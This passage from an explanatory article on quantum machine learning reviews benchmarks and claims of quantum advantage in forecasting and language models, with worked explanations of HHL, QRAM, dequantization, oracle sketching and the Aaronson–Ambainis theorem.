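Bowles and colleagues also tested two models with no entangling gates. These split into separate one-qubit circuits, so a classical computer can simulate them at any size. The unentangled kernel model ranked second, behind the support vector machine and ahead of all the quantum kernel methods. Only the classical network, the hybrid and a quantum Boltzmann machine consistently beat the unentangled network, though data re-uploading sometimes beat it.

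Bowles and colleagues then removed the entangling gates from those three quantum models and retrained them on handwritten digits reduced to at most nine features. The hybrid did just as well as before, data re-uploading did worse, and the Boltzmann machine did somewhat worse. Entanglement may therefore have helped the last two, but removing the gates also leaves a circuit with fewer ways to combine its inputs. They leave open whether a better design without entanglement could recover the loss.

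### Later benchmarks

*Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs of models on supervised and reinforcement learning. The quantum models did not beat the classical ones in overall prediction, stability or training time, but they showed some promise in filtering noise and limiting false positives.

Results in medicine are similar. *Matched but Not Better* (2026) found that quantum models matched classical ones on six clinical datasets but did not beat them. It used equivalence testing, which checks whether two scores are within a margin chosen in advance. The paper also cites a 2025 review of quantum machine learning for digital health, which started with 4,915 records and examined 46 studies in detail. Only 16 of the 46 had used quantum hardware or simulated its noise, and the review found no clear evidence of a quantum advantage. *Non-variational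 supervised quantum kernel methods* reports that quantum kernels rarely show consistent or statistically significant gains once researchers carefully tune the classical models. The width of the kernel and the scaling of the inputs can matter more than whether the kernel is quantum.

One result in reinforcement learning is more favourable to quantum models. *Benchmarking Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that adding parameters to the classical model brought its performance close to the quantum model's, but the improvement levelled off before the classical model was significantly better. The researchers did not claim a quantum advantage, because they couldn't be sure they had found the best classical model, and because an advantage also requires a problem that classical computers can't handle.

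### Recent claims of better performance

Researchers have made stronger claims for several recent experiments. Hou, Hua and colleagues forecast the weather with nine atomic nuclei (*High-Accuracy Temporal Prediction via Experimental Quantum Reservoir Computing in Correlated Spins*, 2025). Wang, Xue and colleagues used small quantum circuits to stabilize forecasts of chaotic systems (*Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Predicting Spatiotemporal Chaos with Practical Quantum Advantage*, 2025). Kim, Mei and colleagues added a quantum layer to a language model (*Quantum Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, 2025). Multiverse Computing added quantum circuits to a much larger language model, as reported in Live Science's *Scientists trained an AI model using an IBM quantum computer* and other news reports.

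| Task and data | Quantum part | Classical comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi temperature up to 45 days ahead; 600 training days | 9 spins, real device | Networks of 500 to 10,000 nodes | Similar to 1,000 nodes; better than 10,000 after an extra classical step |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation; 1,200 trajectories, 80% for training | 10 qubits, simulated | Same model without the circuit | 17.25% lower squared error |
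| Two-dimensional Kolmogorov flow; 64 × 64 grid | 10 qubits, simulated | Same model without the circuit | 6.57% lower squared error |
| Turbulent channel flow; 64 × 64 grid | 15 qubits, simulated and on a real device | Same model without the circuit; three other classical models | More realistic long forecasts |
| Sentiment of sentences | Various circuits, simulated | Classical models of similar size | Up to 3.14% higher accuracy |
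| Next-word prediction with Llama 3.1 8B | Small circuits on a 156-qubit processor | Llama without the circuits | 1.4% lower perplexity |

### Nine spins and the weather in Delhi

A reservoir is a fixed system that mixes each new input with traces of earlier ones. Training adjusts only the final weighted sum of its outputs. Because the quantum part is not trained, a quantum reservoir avoids barren plateaus, but it is also not strictly a quantum neural network. Hou and colleagues built their reservoir from four carbon and five hydrogen nuclei in a molecule of crotonic acid. Radio pulses rotate the nuclei by angles that depend on the day's temperature and humidity. The nuclei then interact and gradually relax, so the influence of older days fades. The researchers extract 653 numbers per day from the nuclei's recorded signal.

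Hou and colleagues compared the nine spins with echo state networks, which are classical reservoirs made of simulated neurons. With an ordinary weighted sum as the final step, the spins forecast temperature about as well as a 1,000-node network, and slightly better at longer ranges. They forecast humidity about as well as a 10,000-node network. They beat the 10,000-node network on temperature only after the researchers passed the 653 numbers through support vector regression, a nonlinear classical method.

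The same step did little for the large classical networks. Hou and colleagues attribute this mainly to the number of outputs, because the method works poorly with thousands of them. The quantum network's advantage may therefore come partly from having 653 outputs instead of 10,000. They could test this by keeping only 653 of the classical network's outputs.

The classical network was also weaker than its node count suggests. A 10,000-node network has far more weights than 600 training days can determine, and accuracy had stopped improving at 5,000 nodes. The weather comparison includes no other kind of model. Temperature 45 days ahead depends heavily on the season, so a simple seasonal average would have been a useful baseline. Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, called the result the first experimental proof of a real quantum advantage on practical tasks, but did not mention the extra classical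 step.

There is better evidence that the quantum correlations improve predictions. Hou and colleagues simulated a version in which each spin was an ordinary classical magnet. On a standard set of artificial time series, the classical spins explained less than 75% of the variation on average, while the real spins made nearly perfect predictions. But a full description of nine quantum spins takes only 4⁹, or about 262,000, numbers. Hou and colleagues also simulated the quantum version on an ordinary computer, with qualitatively similar results, so at this size a forecaster could use the correlations without a quantum device.

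### Chaotic flows

A classical model forecasts a chaotic system by predicting the next moment, feeding that prediction back in, and repeating. Small errors grow until the forecast no longer looks like the real system. The system's long-run statistics, such as how often each velocity occurs, are much more stable. Wang and colleagues trained a quantum circuit to generate samples with those statistics and then froze it. While training the classical model, they penalized it whenever the statistics of its predictions drifted from the circuit's.

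SciTechDaily's *AI Meets Quantum Computing and the Predictions Get Scary Accurate* (2026), a press account from University College London, says the method was about 20% more accurate and needed hundreds of times less memory. It quotes Wang as saying the method appears to demonstrate a practical quantum advantage, meaning the quantum computer does better than classical computing alone.

The closest figure in the research paper is the 17.25% (± 5.25 percentage points) reduction in error. Both that figure and the 6.57% (± 3.68) came from a simulated circuit. An IQM quantum processor trained the circuit only for the turbulent channel flow. In that test, the classical model on its own produced an almost static flow, while the models guided by a circuit kept a realistic structure. The circuit trained on an ordinary computer also closely matched the true flow. This is good evidence for the method,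 but it contradicts the claim that classical computing could not achieve the result.

The memory saving is measured against the raw data, with the circuit taking 2.3 megabytes instead of 500 for the channel flow. Any summary of the statistics would be much smaller than the raw data. A 15-qubit circuit describes 32,768 probabilities, which take about 131 kilobytes in a plain table at ordinary precision. The circuit's file takes 4.3 kilobytes, so it is still 30 times smaller, but the difference is only about 127 kilobytes, which few people need to save. With 10 qubits, the table takes about 4 kilobytes and the circuit's file takes between 1 and 1.4.

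Wang and colleagues tested a classical generator in place of the circuit, a comparison many studies omit. With about 300 parameters, roughly the circuit's size, the generator produced only a blurred average of the flow. With more than 120,000, it matched the large-scale statistics, but the forecasts settled into a nearly fixed pattern and lost fine detail. These results support the claim that the circuit is compact. However, the main comparison leaves out the simplest substitute, a table of how often each pattern occurs in the training data. Without that test, we can't rule out that the improvement might come from giving the classical model any accurate statistical target.

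### Quantum layers in language models

Training a whole language model on a quantum computer is far out of reach, so researchers attach a small quantum circuit to a model that already works. Kim and colleagues at IonQ used a classical network to turn each sentence into a list of numbers and a simulated quantum circuit to help classify its sentiment. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of qubits. They fairly compared the hybrid with classical models of similar size. The largest gain across the settings they tried was 3.14%, which partly reflects luck because it is the best of many results.

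A follow-up, *Measuring Accuracy and Energy-to-Solution of Quantum Fine-Tuning of Foundational AI Models* (2026), ran trained circuits of this kind on a trapped-ion processor. It argues that at scale such processors will probably need less time and energy than simulating the same circuits classically with matrix product states, a compressed representation. But a developer who wants to classify sentences has no reason to simulate a quantum circuit, so the relevant comparison is with the energy an ordinary classical layer would use.

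Multiverse Computing froze the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and inserted small trainable blocks with about 6,000 parameters in total. Borja Aizpurua, who led the work, explains in 24tv.ua's *Новую модель ИИ обучили с помощью квантового компьютера* that his team trains the blocks on classical hardware and then runs them on the quantum processor, so the quantum computer did none of the training, despite the headlines.

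Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. A 1.4% reduction means the model typically gives the right word a probability about 1.4% higher than before, for example 20.3% instead of 20%. News reports describe questions that only the modified model answered correctly, such as which of the giant planets have rings, but a few examples don't show how many other answers went from right to wrong. The reported gain is measured against the original Llama, so it could come from adding any small trained block, quantum or not. According to OKDIARIO's *Científicos entrenan una IA con un ordenador cuántico de IMB*, the researchers say they have not yet shown an advantage over classical computers.

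In September 2026 Multiverse Computing announced a coding model partly tuned on text from a hybrid quantum language model (*Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data*). The company also broadened the training data, shortened the model's answers and removed some of its refusals, so a better score for the new version wouldn't show that the quantum text helped.

### How a comparison can mislead

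Small circuits can take in only a few dozen numbers, so researchers shrink their data to fit. The standard images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels each. Of 15 randomly chosen quantum papers that Bowles and colleagues examined, all using these images, more than half reduced the images first, and most of the others relied on a classical layer to do it. At a resolution of 4 × 4 pixels, 70% of the test images also appear in the training set. Eleven of the 15 papers used only two of the ten digits, and a linear classifier can tell 0 from 1 with almost 100% accuracy. A high score on such a task is weak evidence of a model's ability, even though the full dataset is a well-known benchmark.

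Selective reporting can reverse a result even when no one is dishonest. Bowles and colleagues imagine 100 researchers who each try 20 quantum designs and publish the best one alongside a single classical model. If quantum models really average 55% accuracy and classical models 65%, with some spread in both, the published results would average 74% for quantum models and 65% for classical ones.

In a hybrid model, the classical part may account for most of the accuracy. *Tailor Made Embeddings for Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) describes a classical network that learns to compress data into a form suited to a quantum circuit. The circuit reached 98.5% accuracy, while an ordinary neural network given the same compressed inputs reached 99.7%. The paper reports both figures and attributes the gap to the circuit's limited capacity. A reader who saw only the 98.5% might credit the circuit with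 accuracy that depended on the classical compression.

A strict protocol guards against most of this. *Engineered Learning Problems on Noisy Quantum Processors* (2026) compares quantum kernels with eleven classical baselines, all given the same inputs, labels and tuning procedure. It also includes versions of the baselines tuned directly on the test set. That would normally be cheating, but here it favours the classical side, so any remaining quantum lead is more convincing.

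### Swapping out the quantum part

The most informative control for a hybrid model replaces the quantum circuit with a classical module of the same size and retrains it. Suppose a frozen language model answers 80% of questions correctly, and 83% after a team adds a quantum layer with 6,000 parameters. The three-point gain could come from the circuit or from the additional training and parameters. To find out, the team should train a classical layer of the same size, in the same position and on the same data. If that also reaches 83%, the circuit has no accuracy advantage. If it reaches 81%, two of the three points depend on the circuit, and retraining the circuit without entangling gates would show whether entanglement matters. Each version needs the same tuning effort and several random starts, since a difference of a point or two can easily be chance.

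In a small test on data with two features, Bowles and colleagues replaced the quantum circuit in their best hybrid with a classical layer, which rearranged the data in much the same way. This fits the hybrid's results elsewhere, which closely followed those of the ordinary neural network.

"Same size" is hard to define for quantum and classical models because an angle in a circuit and a weight in a classical network do different jobs and require very different amounts of resources to use. For this reason, Bowles and colleagues did not match parameter counts in their main comparison. Matching the counts tests whether a circuit performs better per parameter. To find out whether the circuit is worth the resources it uses, researchers also have to enlarge the classical module until it stops improving.

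### From small tasks to large ones

A ten-qubit model may beat classical models on a benchmark because its built-in assumptions suit the data, but a laptop can simulate ten qubits, so anyone can get the same benefit without quantum hardware. The result is evidence for quantum hardware only if the lead persists in circuits too large to simulate. *Benchmarking Quantum Reinforcement Learning* therefore calls for an argument that a small-scale lead will last as problems grow.

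The same limitation applies when quantum models lose. Bowles and colleagues warn that results on small datasets can't establish what happens on large ones, because deep learning behaves in surprisingly different ways with a lot of data. Gili and Bradshaw (2026) write in *Inherent interpretability provides inherent value in quantum machine learning* that we won't know how large quantum networks perform until we can test them.

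Supporters of quantum networks can also point out that classical deep learning advanced mostly by experiment. Engineers built networks that worked long before anyone could explain why they did so well on new data, and demanding theory first would have held the field back. This is a good reason to keep experimenting with quantum networks. But those engineers could test larger networks on computers they already had, and performance kept improving as they added size and data. Quantum researchers have little evidence of such a trend. Kim and colleagues saw accuracy rise with the number of qubits in their simulations, whereas Bowles and colleagues saw no relative improvement as their tasks became harder. Barren plateaus and rising training times also make quantum networks riskier to scale up.

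Gili and Bradshaw suggest that researchers stop trying to rival large neural networks. Instead, they propose using the mathematics of quantum information to design models whose structure guarantees understandable behaviour, such as respecting a known symmetry in the data.

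## Proven quantum advantages in learning from classical data

Mathematical proofs can sometimes establish what a large quantum computer could learn, which benchmarks on small circuits can't do. The strongest proofs concern algorithms for fault-tolerant quantum computers rather than variational circuits. Designers work out every gate of these algorithms in advance, so there are no angles to train and no barren plateaus.

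### The linear-systems algorithm

Many learning methods end in a system of linear equations, Ax = b. To fit a linear model, for example, A records how the features vary together, b records how each feature varies with the right answers, and x is the list of weights to find. The HHL algorithm solves such a system in four steps:

1. Load b into the amplitudes of a quantum state. Forty qubits have enough amplitudes for a trillion numbers.
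2. Split the state into the eigenvectors of A, the directions that A stretches or shrinks without turning, and record each stretching factor λ in spare qubits.
3. Rotate one more qubit so that its amplitude for 1 is proportional to 1/λ.
4. Undo step 2 and measure the extra qubit. If the result is 1, the remaining qubits hold x in their amplitudes. If it is 0, start again.

In the equations ¾x₁ + ¼x₂ = 1 and ¼x₁ + ¾x₂ = 0, the coefficient matrix A leaves the direction (1, 1) unchanged and halves the direction (1, −1). The right-hand side, b = (1, 0), contains equal parts of both. Dividing these parts by 1 and ½ keeps the first and doubles the second, which gives the solution x = (1.5, −0.5). The quantum computer produces amplitudes in the ratio 3 to −1. Measuring them returns "position 1" with probability 9/10 and "position 2" with probability 1/10, but never the numbers 1.5 and −0.5.

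HHL's running time grows as log N × s²κ²/ε, where N is the number of equations, s is the number of nonzero entries in each row of A, κ is the ratio of A's largest stretching factor to its smallest, and ε is the error. Later versions need about log N × sκ × log(1/ε) steps. For a trillion equations with s = 10, κ = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 200,000 steps, ignoring constants. Conjugate gradients, a standard classical method, would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ steps. This is 2.5 billion times as many, but the difference is too small to offset a 10¹³-fold slowdown from quantum hardware.

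In *Read the fine print* (2015), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed four conditions for the speed-up:

- The numbers in b must be quick to load. If loading N numbers takes N steps, the speed-up is gone before the algorithm starts.
- The quantum computer must be able to apply A efficiently. This usually means that A consists mostly of zeros and that a simple rule locates the other entries.
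- κ must stay small. If κ grows in proportion to N, so does the running time.
- The user must need only a summary of x, because reading out all N entries takes at least N runs.

A problem that meets all four conditions may still have a fast classical solution, since a classical algorithm can exploit the same conditions.

### Quantum random access memory

QRAM is the usual way to meet the first condition. Given a superposition of addresses i, it attaches the stored value xᵢ to each one. The best-known design routes the query through a binary tree of switches, with one stored value at the end of each branch. A query to a memory with a trillion entries passes through only 40 levels, so it can be fast. But a superposition of all the addresses uses every branch, so the tree needs about a trillion switches, each of which must preserve the superposition.

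Jaques and Rattew (2023), in *QRAM*, distinguish two ways to build this. An active QRAM needs outside control for every operation, as an error-corrected quantum circuit does, so a trillion switches need hardware comparable to a trillion small controllers. If those controllers were ordinary processors, they could each take a few entries of the matrix and solve the linear system in parallel, often about as fast as the quantum computer. They conclude that active QRAM would therefore offer no quantum advantage in many applications, even if the hardware worked perfectly.

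A passive QRAM would carry out a query with no outside control or energy after the start, much as a system of lenses directs light. This would save the resources that controllers use, but the memory would have to route each query accurately without active error correction. Hann and colleagues showed in 2021 that the error of a tree-shaped memory grows only as a power of log N. But Jaques and Rattew found shortcomings in each of the existing proposals they examined, and they think present designs are unlikely to yield a passive QRAM that uses few resources and scales to large datasets.

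### Tang's classical recommendation algorithm

In 2016 Kerenidis and Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products, which seemed to meet all of Aaronson's conditions. It takes a table of customers and products, and assumes that a small number k of basic tastes explains most people's preferences. It needs to produce only one good suggestion, so it doesn't have to read out a long list. Its running time grows with k and with the logarithm of the table's size, while the classical methods then known took at least as many steps as the table had rows or columns.

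Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, set out to prove that no classical algorithm could match this and instead found one that did. Her paper, *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018), starts from the data structure that the quantum algorithm needs, a tree storing sums of squared entries that lets the computer quickly load a row of the table as amplitudes. A classical computer can use the same tree to pick an entry at random with probability proportional to its square, just as measuring the loaded quantum state would.

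A program can use such samples to estimate the inner product of two vectors. For x = (3, 4) and y = (1, 2), the inner product is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. The program picks position 1 with probability 9/25 and position 2 with probability 16/25, and each time it records 25 × yᵢ/xᵢ, where 25 is the squared length of x. Each record is about 8.33 or 12.5, and the expected value is exactly 11. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy, relative to the lengths of the two vectors, is the same for two entries as for a trillion. Tang combined this technique with an older method that recovers the main patterns of a table from a small random sample of its rows and columns.

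Researchers soon dequantized other algorithms for data with a few dominant patterns, including some for clustering and principal components. The running times of the classical versions grow with high powers of k and of the required precision, so a quantum computer might still be faster by a polynomial factor. Dequantization also doesn't work for the sparse equations HHL targets when they have no small set of dominant patterns. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd proved that such equations can encode any quantum computation, so a fast classical method for solving all of them would eliminate the large speed-ups of quantum computing. But everyday datasets that need this kind of equation and also have a small κ are hard to find.

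### A speed-up from discrete logarithms

Liu, Arunachalam and Temme gave a more direct proof of a quantum advantage in learning from examples in *A rigorous and robust quantum speed-up in supervised machine learning* (2021). Their task uses arithmetic modulo a prime p, which keeps only the remainder after division by p. With p = 11, the first ten powers of 2, starting from 2⁰, are 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3 and 6. The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent that produces it, so the logarithm of 5 is 4. Shor's quantum algorithm can find discrete logarithms efficiently even when p has hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a classical algorithm that can.

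The hidden rule assigns +1 to the half of the numbers whose logarithms lie in one unbroken stretch, and −1 to the rest. If the stretch runs from 1 to 5, the +1 numbers are 2, 4, 8, 5 and 10. In ordinary order, the labels of 1 to 10 are −, +, −, +, +, −, −, +, − and +, which looks random. When the numbers are sorted by logarithm, the +1 labels form a single block, and learning the rule means finding where that block starts.

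The quantum learner uses a kernel that measures closeness in this hidden order. It encodes a number as an equal superposition of that number and the next few in the sequence. With four terms, 2 becomes a superposition of 2, 4, 8 and 5, and 4 becomes a superposition of 4, 8, 5 and 10. These two states share three of their four terms, so their squared overlap is 9/16. The number 9 becomes a superposition of 9, 7, 3 and 6, which has no overlap with the state for 2. A standard classical kernel method can then separate the two classes almost perfectly, even with the errors from a finite number of shots.

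Liu and colleagues prove that a classical learner can't do noticeably better than guessing unless classical computers can compute discrete logarithms efficiently. Training examples don't help because a classical computer can already make its own. It chooses a logarithm, computes the corresponding power, which is easy, and attaches the right label. If such examples were enough to learn the rule, the computer could use them to calculate logarithms. Huang and colleagues found that training data can stand in for a hard computation, and this argument rules that out here.

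The kernel works because its designers knew about the hidden order and built the circuit around it. Anyone with that knowledge and a fault-tolerant quantum computer could also run Shor's algorithm on each input and look for the block directly. Nobody knows of a comparable order in photographs or text that only quantum computers can uncover. Similar photographs tend to have similar labels, which helps classical learners predict the labels of new ones. In the discrete-logarithm task, the labels of neighboring numbers such as 2 and 3 are unrelated.

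### Quantum oracle sketching

In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (April 2026) claimed a provable quantum advantage for ordinary kinds of machine learning that requires neither QRAM nor assumptions about cryptography. The team, from Caltech, MIT, Google and the company Oratomic, includes Preskill, McClean and Huang. McClean and Huang led the earlier studies of barren plateaus and of what training data can replace, so the team knows the objections to quantum learning well.

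Their method, quantum oracle sketching, receives one random example at a time, uses it to make a small change to a quantum state, and discards it, so it never stores the dataset. The small changes add up to an approximation of an oracle, the operation through which many quantum algorithms access data. An algorithm can call the oracle on a superposition of inputs, and each call is a query.

Suppose there are four items, each labelled 0 or 1, and the oracle must flip the sign of the amplitude of every item labelled 1. The device receives 400 random examples. Whenever an item labelled 1 appears, the device rotates the phase of that item's amplitude by π/100 and leaves the other amplitudes unchanged. Each item appears about 100 times, so the rotations for an item labelled 1 add up to about π, which flips the sign of its amplitude.

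The count typically differs from 100 by about 9, so the total phase is off by about 0.27 radians. Errors in either direction are equally likely and mostly cancel on average, leaving an error of about half the average squared phase error, or 0.04. For N items and M examples, this remaining error is proportional to N/M. Zhao and colleagues emphasize that random rotations in general have a much larger error, proportional to N²/M. Their rotations do better because each example affects only its own item, so errors don't build up from one item to another.

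A useful algorithm makes many queries, and the device has to build each one from fresh examples. If the algorithm makes Q queries and can tolerate a total error of ε, each query may have an error of only ε/Q and therefore takes about NQ/ε examples. The total is

M ≈ NQ²/ε.

For a million items, 100 queries and an error of 0.1, the number of examples needed is 10⁶ × 10⁴/0.1, or 10¹¹, ignoring constants. Each item must appear about 100,000 times. At one microsecond per example, the job takes 28 hours. But each example requires a gate that acts on all 20 address qubits. If that gate takes 20 error-corrected operations, at 20,000 operations a second, the job takes about three years. A laptop can store the million labels in 125 kilobytes.

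Zhao and colleagues prove that no method of building queries from random examples can improve on the NQ²/ε scaling. They extend their method to lists of numbers, sparse matrices, noisy data and examples that don't all appear equally often. The extended method lets a quantum computer run algorithms descended from HHL on streamed data, which deals with Aaronson's first condition.

They deal with the fourth condition by measuring the final state with a variant of the classical shadows described earlier. The results form a small classical model that can label any number of new inputs without the quantum computer. This works because classifying an input needs only the sign of one inner product, rather than the whole list of weights. The second and third conditions still apply, so the data must be sparse and the equations' κ must not be large.

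### Why a classical machine needs more memory

The main theorem covers three tasks: estimating a property of the solution to a linear system, sorting items into two classes, and reducing many features to one principal component. In the classification task, each of N items has D features, and the learner sees a number of random examples that grows roughly in proportion to N. A quantum computer can then predict the labels of new items with a memory that grows only as a power of log D. A classical machine with a memory of D^0.99, or D to any other power below 1, can't do this, however long it computes.

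The proof starts with a simpler problem in which each useful fact about the data is scattered across blocks of N noisy examples. To recover a fact, the classical machine has to remember something from one block and combine it with the next. A machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from block to block, so it collects at most about S × M/N bits from M examples. If the problem requires Q_C classical queries, the machine needs about that many bits, so

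M × S ≥ N × Q_C, up to a constant.

The quantum computer needs M = NQ² examples at a fixed error. A classical machine given the same number of examples therefore needs a memory of at least about Q_C/Q².

By this formula, a quantum algorithm gives a memory advantage only if it saves more than a quadratic factor in queries. Grover's search saves exactly a quadratic factor, so the bound is N/(√N)² = 1 and there is no advantage. Zhao and colleagues instead use Forrelation, the problem of deciding whether one list of signs matches the Fourier transform of another unusually well. A quantum computer can solve it with a fixed number of queries, but a classical computer needs almost N queries and therefore almost N bits of memory. They then show that the classification, linear-system and principal-component tasks are general enough to contain such problems.

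The theorem relies on quantum mechanics but not on any unproven assumption about computing, so it would hold even if classical computers could simulate quantum ones efficiently. The discrete-logarithm result, by contrast, would no longer hold if someone found a fast classical algorithm for discrete logarithms.

Quantum machines also need fewer examples when the data keep changing. Film reviewers' vocabulary may drift, for example, while the difference between praise and complaint stays about the same. If the dataset changes completely after each stretch of examples but the rule stays the same, a classical machine with too little memory has to start again every time. The number of examples it needs then grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

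### Film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues tested the size of the advantage on film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and on measurements of gene activity in single blood cells. The two tasks were classifying the data and reducing it to one principal component. To see how performance depends on memory, they randomly merged words or genes into smaller numbers of groups and also tried other standard ways of compressing a data stream.

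To reach the same final performance, the quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. The classical streaming methods needed about 10,000 times as much memory, and the methods that store the whole sparse matrix or use QRAM needed about a million times as much. Further tests on social-media topics and drug discovery also suggested that the quantum method needs less memory.

The team predicted the quantum algorithm's performance from its guarantees, without running it on a quantum computer. They didn't simulate the full circuits either, because deep circuits on about 60 qubits are too hard to simulate. They did simulate the sketching step on random functions, lists and matrices, and the number of examples needed closely matched the theory.

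The comparison counts one logical qubit as equal to one stored number. If 60 logical qubits replace a million times as many numbers, the classical machine stores 60 million numbers, or 240 megabytes at four bytes each, which is less memory than a phone has. The streaming methods would need about 2.4 megabytes. The quantum computer would need 240,000 physical qubits, based on the earlier estimate of 4,000 per logical qubit. Zhao and colleagues gave every method as many examples and as much time as it needed, so these results measure only memory.

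The classical baselines are general-purpose algorithms with guarantees for any suitable dataset. The team leaves dataset-specific methods for future work. These could narrow the gap considerably, because film reviews have patterns that a general algorithm doesn't assume. For example, a small neural network doesn't need to reproduce the exact linear classifier to predict whether a reviewer liked the film.

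Zhao and colleagues address the related objection that their proof depends on specially constructed datasets. They reply that only the proof of classical difficulty uses them. The quantum algorithm works on every dataset that meets the conditions, and any classical algorithm that did the same would have to handle the constructed datasets too. This improves on the discrete-logarithm task, where the quantum algorithm doesn't work on any other problem. But the proof of classical difficulty concerns the worst case, so a classical algorithm might still work well on the datasets developers actually need to handle.

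### Whether the dataset's memory limits AI training

For a fixed dataset, the proven advantage disappears when the classical machine has enough memory to hold the data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the classical machine's running time then grows about as fast as the quantum computer's, and that the classical machine may be faster in practice because its gates are faster. Loading the data takes up most of the quantum computer's running time, and no quantum algorithm can avoid this step. They suggest that many of the small rotations could run in parallel because their order doesn't matter, which might greatly shorten the running time. Nobody has yet designed such a machine in detail.

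Memory for the dataset does not limit the training of the largest AI models. A dataset of 10¹³ tokens takes about 40 terabytes at four bytes per token, which fits on two large hard drives. With 100 queries and an error of 0.1, sketching a dataset of 10¹³ entries would require 10¹⁸ examples, which would take more than 30,000 years at one microsecond each.

Developers run short of fast memory, but the model takes up most of it. Training commonly keeps about 16 bytes for each weight, including its gradient and the optimizer's running averages. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs about 16 terabytes, the full memory of 200 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The training program already reads the text in small batches and discards each batch after use, as sketching does. To relieve the shortage, a quantum method would have to shrink the network itself. The theorem's small models are linear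 classifiers and principal components, and no similar theorem covers a network with many layers.

The best uses are probably in science. Particle colliders and telescopes that survey the whole sky can produce data faster than anyone can store it. Zhao and colleagues argue that a small quantum machine could learn from a few runs of an experiment where a classical machine would need far more memory or runs. If the quantum computer could process data as fast as the instrument produced it, its slow gates wouldn't matter. They extrapolate that a few hundred logical qubits could outperform even extremely large classical systems, though they say this ignores running time. They also expect the method to extend to differential equations, optimization and recommendation systems. For recommendation systems, Tang's classical algorithm removed the exponential quantum advantage in time, but an exponential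 advantage in memory may remain.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

Discrete logarithms and Forrelation both involve inputs with a special structure. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis noticed that earlier proofs of quantum advantage did too, as Quanta Magazine (2022) recounts, and conjectured in the late 2000s that dramatic speed-ups on unstructured inputs don't exist. David Turturean's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (November 2026) settled the question for one precise measure of speed.

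That measure is the number of queries to the input. Matt Swayne, in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), compares the input to a row of closed boxes, each holding a 0 or a 1. A classical query opens one box. A quantum query acts on many boxes in superposition but doesn't reveal everything inside them. Suppose a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question after T queries. The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a classical algorithm can estimate the quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes using a number of queries that grows only as a fixed power of T.

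The probability of answering yes is a polynomial p in the input bits, with values between 0 and 1 and a degree d of at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in p when that bit flips. Turturean proves that some bit has an influence of at least (v/d)⁷, where v is the variance of p over random inputs. So if the answer varies noticeably from input to input, at least one bit must have a noticeable effect on p.

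This bound has to depend on the degree. In a majority vote among about a million random bits, the result has the largest variance a yes-or-no answer can have, but flipping any one bit changes it less than one time in a thousand. Each bit can have so little influence only because the vote's polynomial has a high degree, and a quantum algorithm that makes few queries can't produce a polynomial of such high degree.

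The argument uses what Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, call fractional certificates. A certificate for an input assigns a weight to each bit so that flipping any group of bits changes p by at most the group's total weight. Earlier work had shown that a polynomial of degree d has certificates whose weights add up to at most a constant times d². Turturean adds an inequality for functions that output only 0 or 1. It shows that if typical inputs for each output value have certificates with small total weight, some bit must have a large influence. The proof applies this inequality to p by considering whether p is above or below a threshold, then combining the results for many thresholds.

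The classical algorithm follows from repeated use of the theorem:

1. Calculate which bit has the largest influence on p, and query it.
2. Substitute the answer into p, which leaves a polynomial in the other bits.
3. Repeat until the remaining polynomial hardly varies, then output its average.

The influences of all the bits add up to at most 2T at the start, and each query reduces this total, on average, by the influence of the bit it reads. Every bit the algorithm reads has an influence above a known minimum, so the number of queries is limited. To come within ε of the right probability on all but a fraction δ of the inputs, the algorithm needs at most (4T)⁸/(ε¹⁴δ⁸) queries.

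Although that bound is polynomial, it is about 7 × 10³⁴ for ten quantum queries and ε = δ = 0.1, so it improves on reading every bit only if the input is longer than that. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) gives a much better bound for a closely related task, deciding yes or no correctly on most of the inputs where the question has an answer. This bound grows as T⁶/(ε²δ²), where δ is now the share of inputs that have an answer and ε is the share of those that the algorithm may get wrong. If every input has an answer, the bound for ten quantum queries and ε = 0.1 is about 10⁸ classical queries, ignoring a constant factor.

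### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not limit savings in computing time, so it does not affect the discrete-logarithm speed-up. A 2,048-bit number takes at most 2,048 queries to read, yet no known classical algorithm can factor a hard number of that length in a reasonable time. The classical algorithm may also need an enormous amount of computation to choose the most influential bit, which the query count does not include.

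It doesn't contradict the memory theorem either. Two random lists of signs almost never match in the sense Forrelation requires, so a classical program that always answers "no match" is right on nearly all random inputs. The quantum advantage appears only when the inputs are chosen to be either clearly matched or clearly unmatched.

The conjecture originally concerned bits that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (Girish, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) shows that if it holds for those bits, it also holds for biased bits and for random inputs with a fixed share of ones. Text and images have structure that these inputs lack, so a quantum speed-up in queries remains possible for them. But structure alone doesn't produce a speed-up, and the known speed-ups rely on kinds of structure that nobody has found in everyday data.

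Search problems, where the algorithm must find an answer instead of saying yes or no, behave differently. Blanc and colleagues point out that Yamakawa and Zhandry found a search problem on random inputs that a quantum computer can solve with polynomially many queries, while any classical computer needs exponentially many. Researchers also don't yet know whether quantum computers can efficiently decide more questions than classical ones when both can consult the same random table. Proving a strong form of this advantage would now require proving that quantum computers are more powerful even without the table, which nobody knows how to do.

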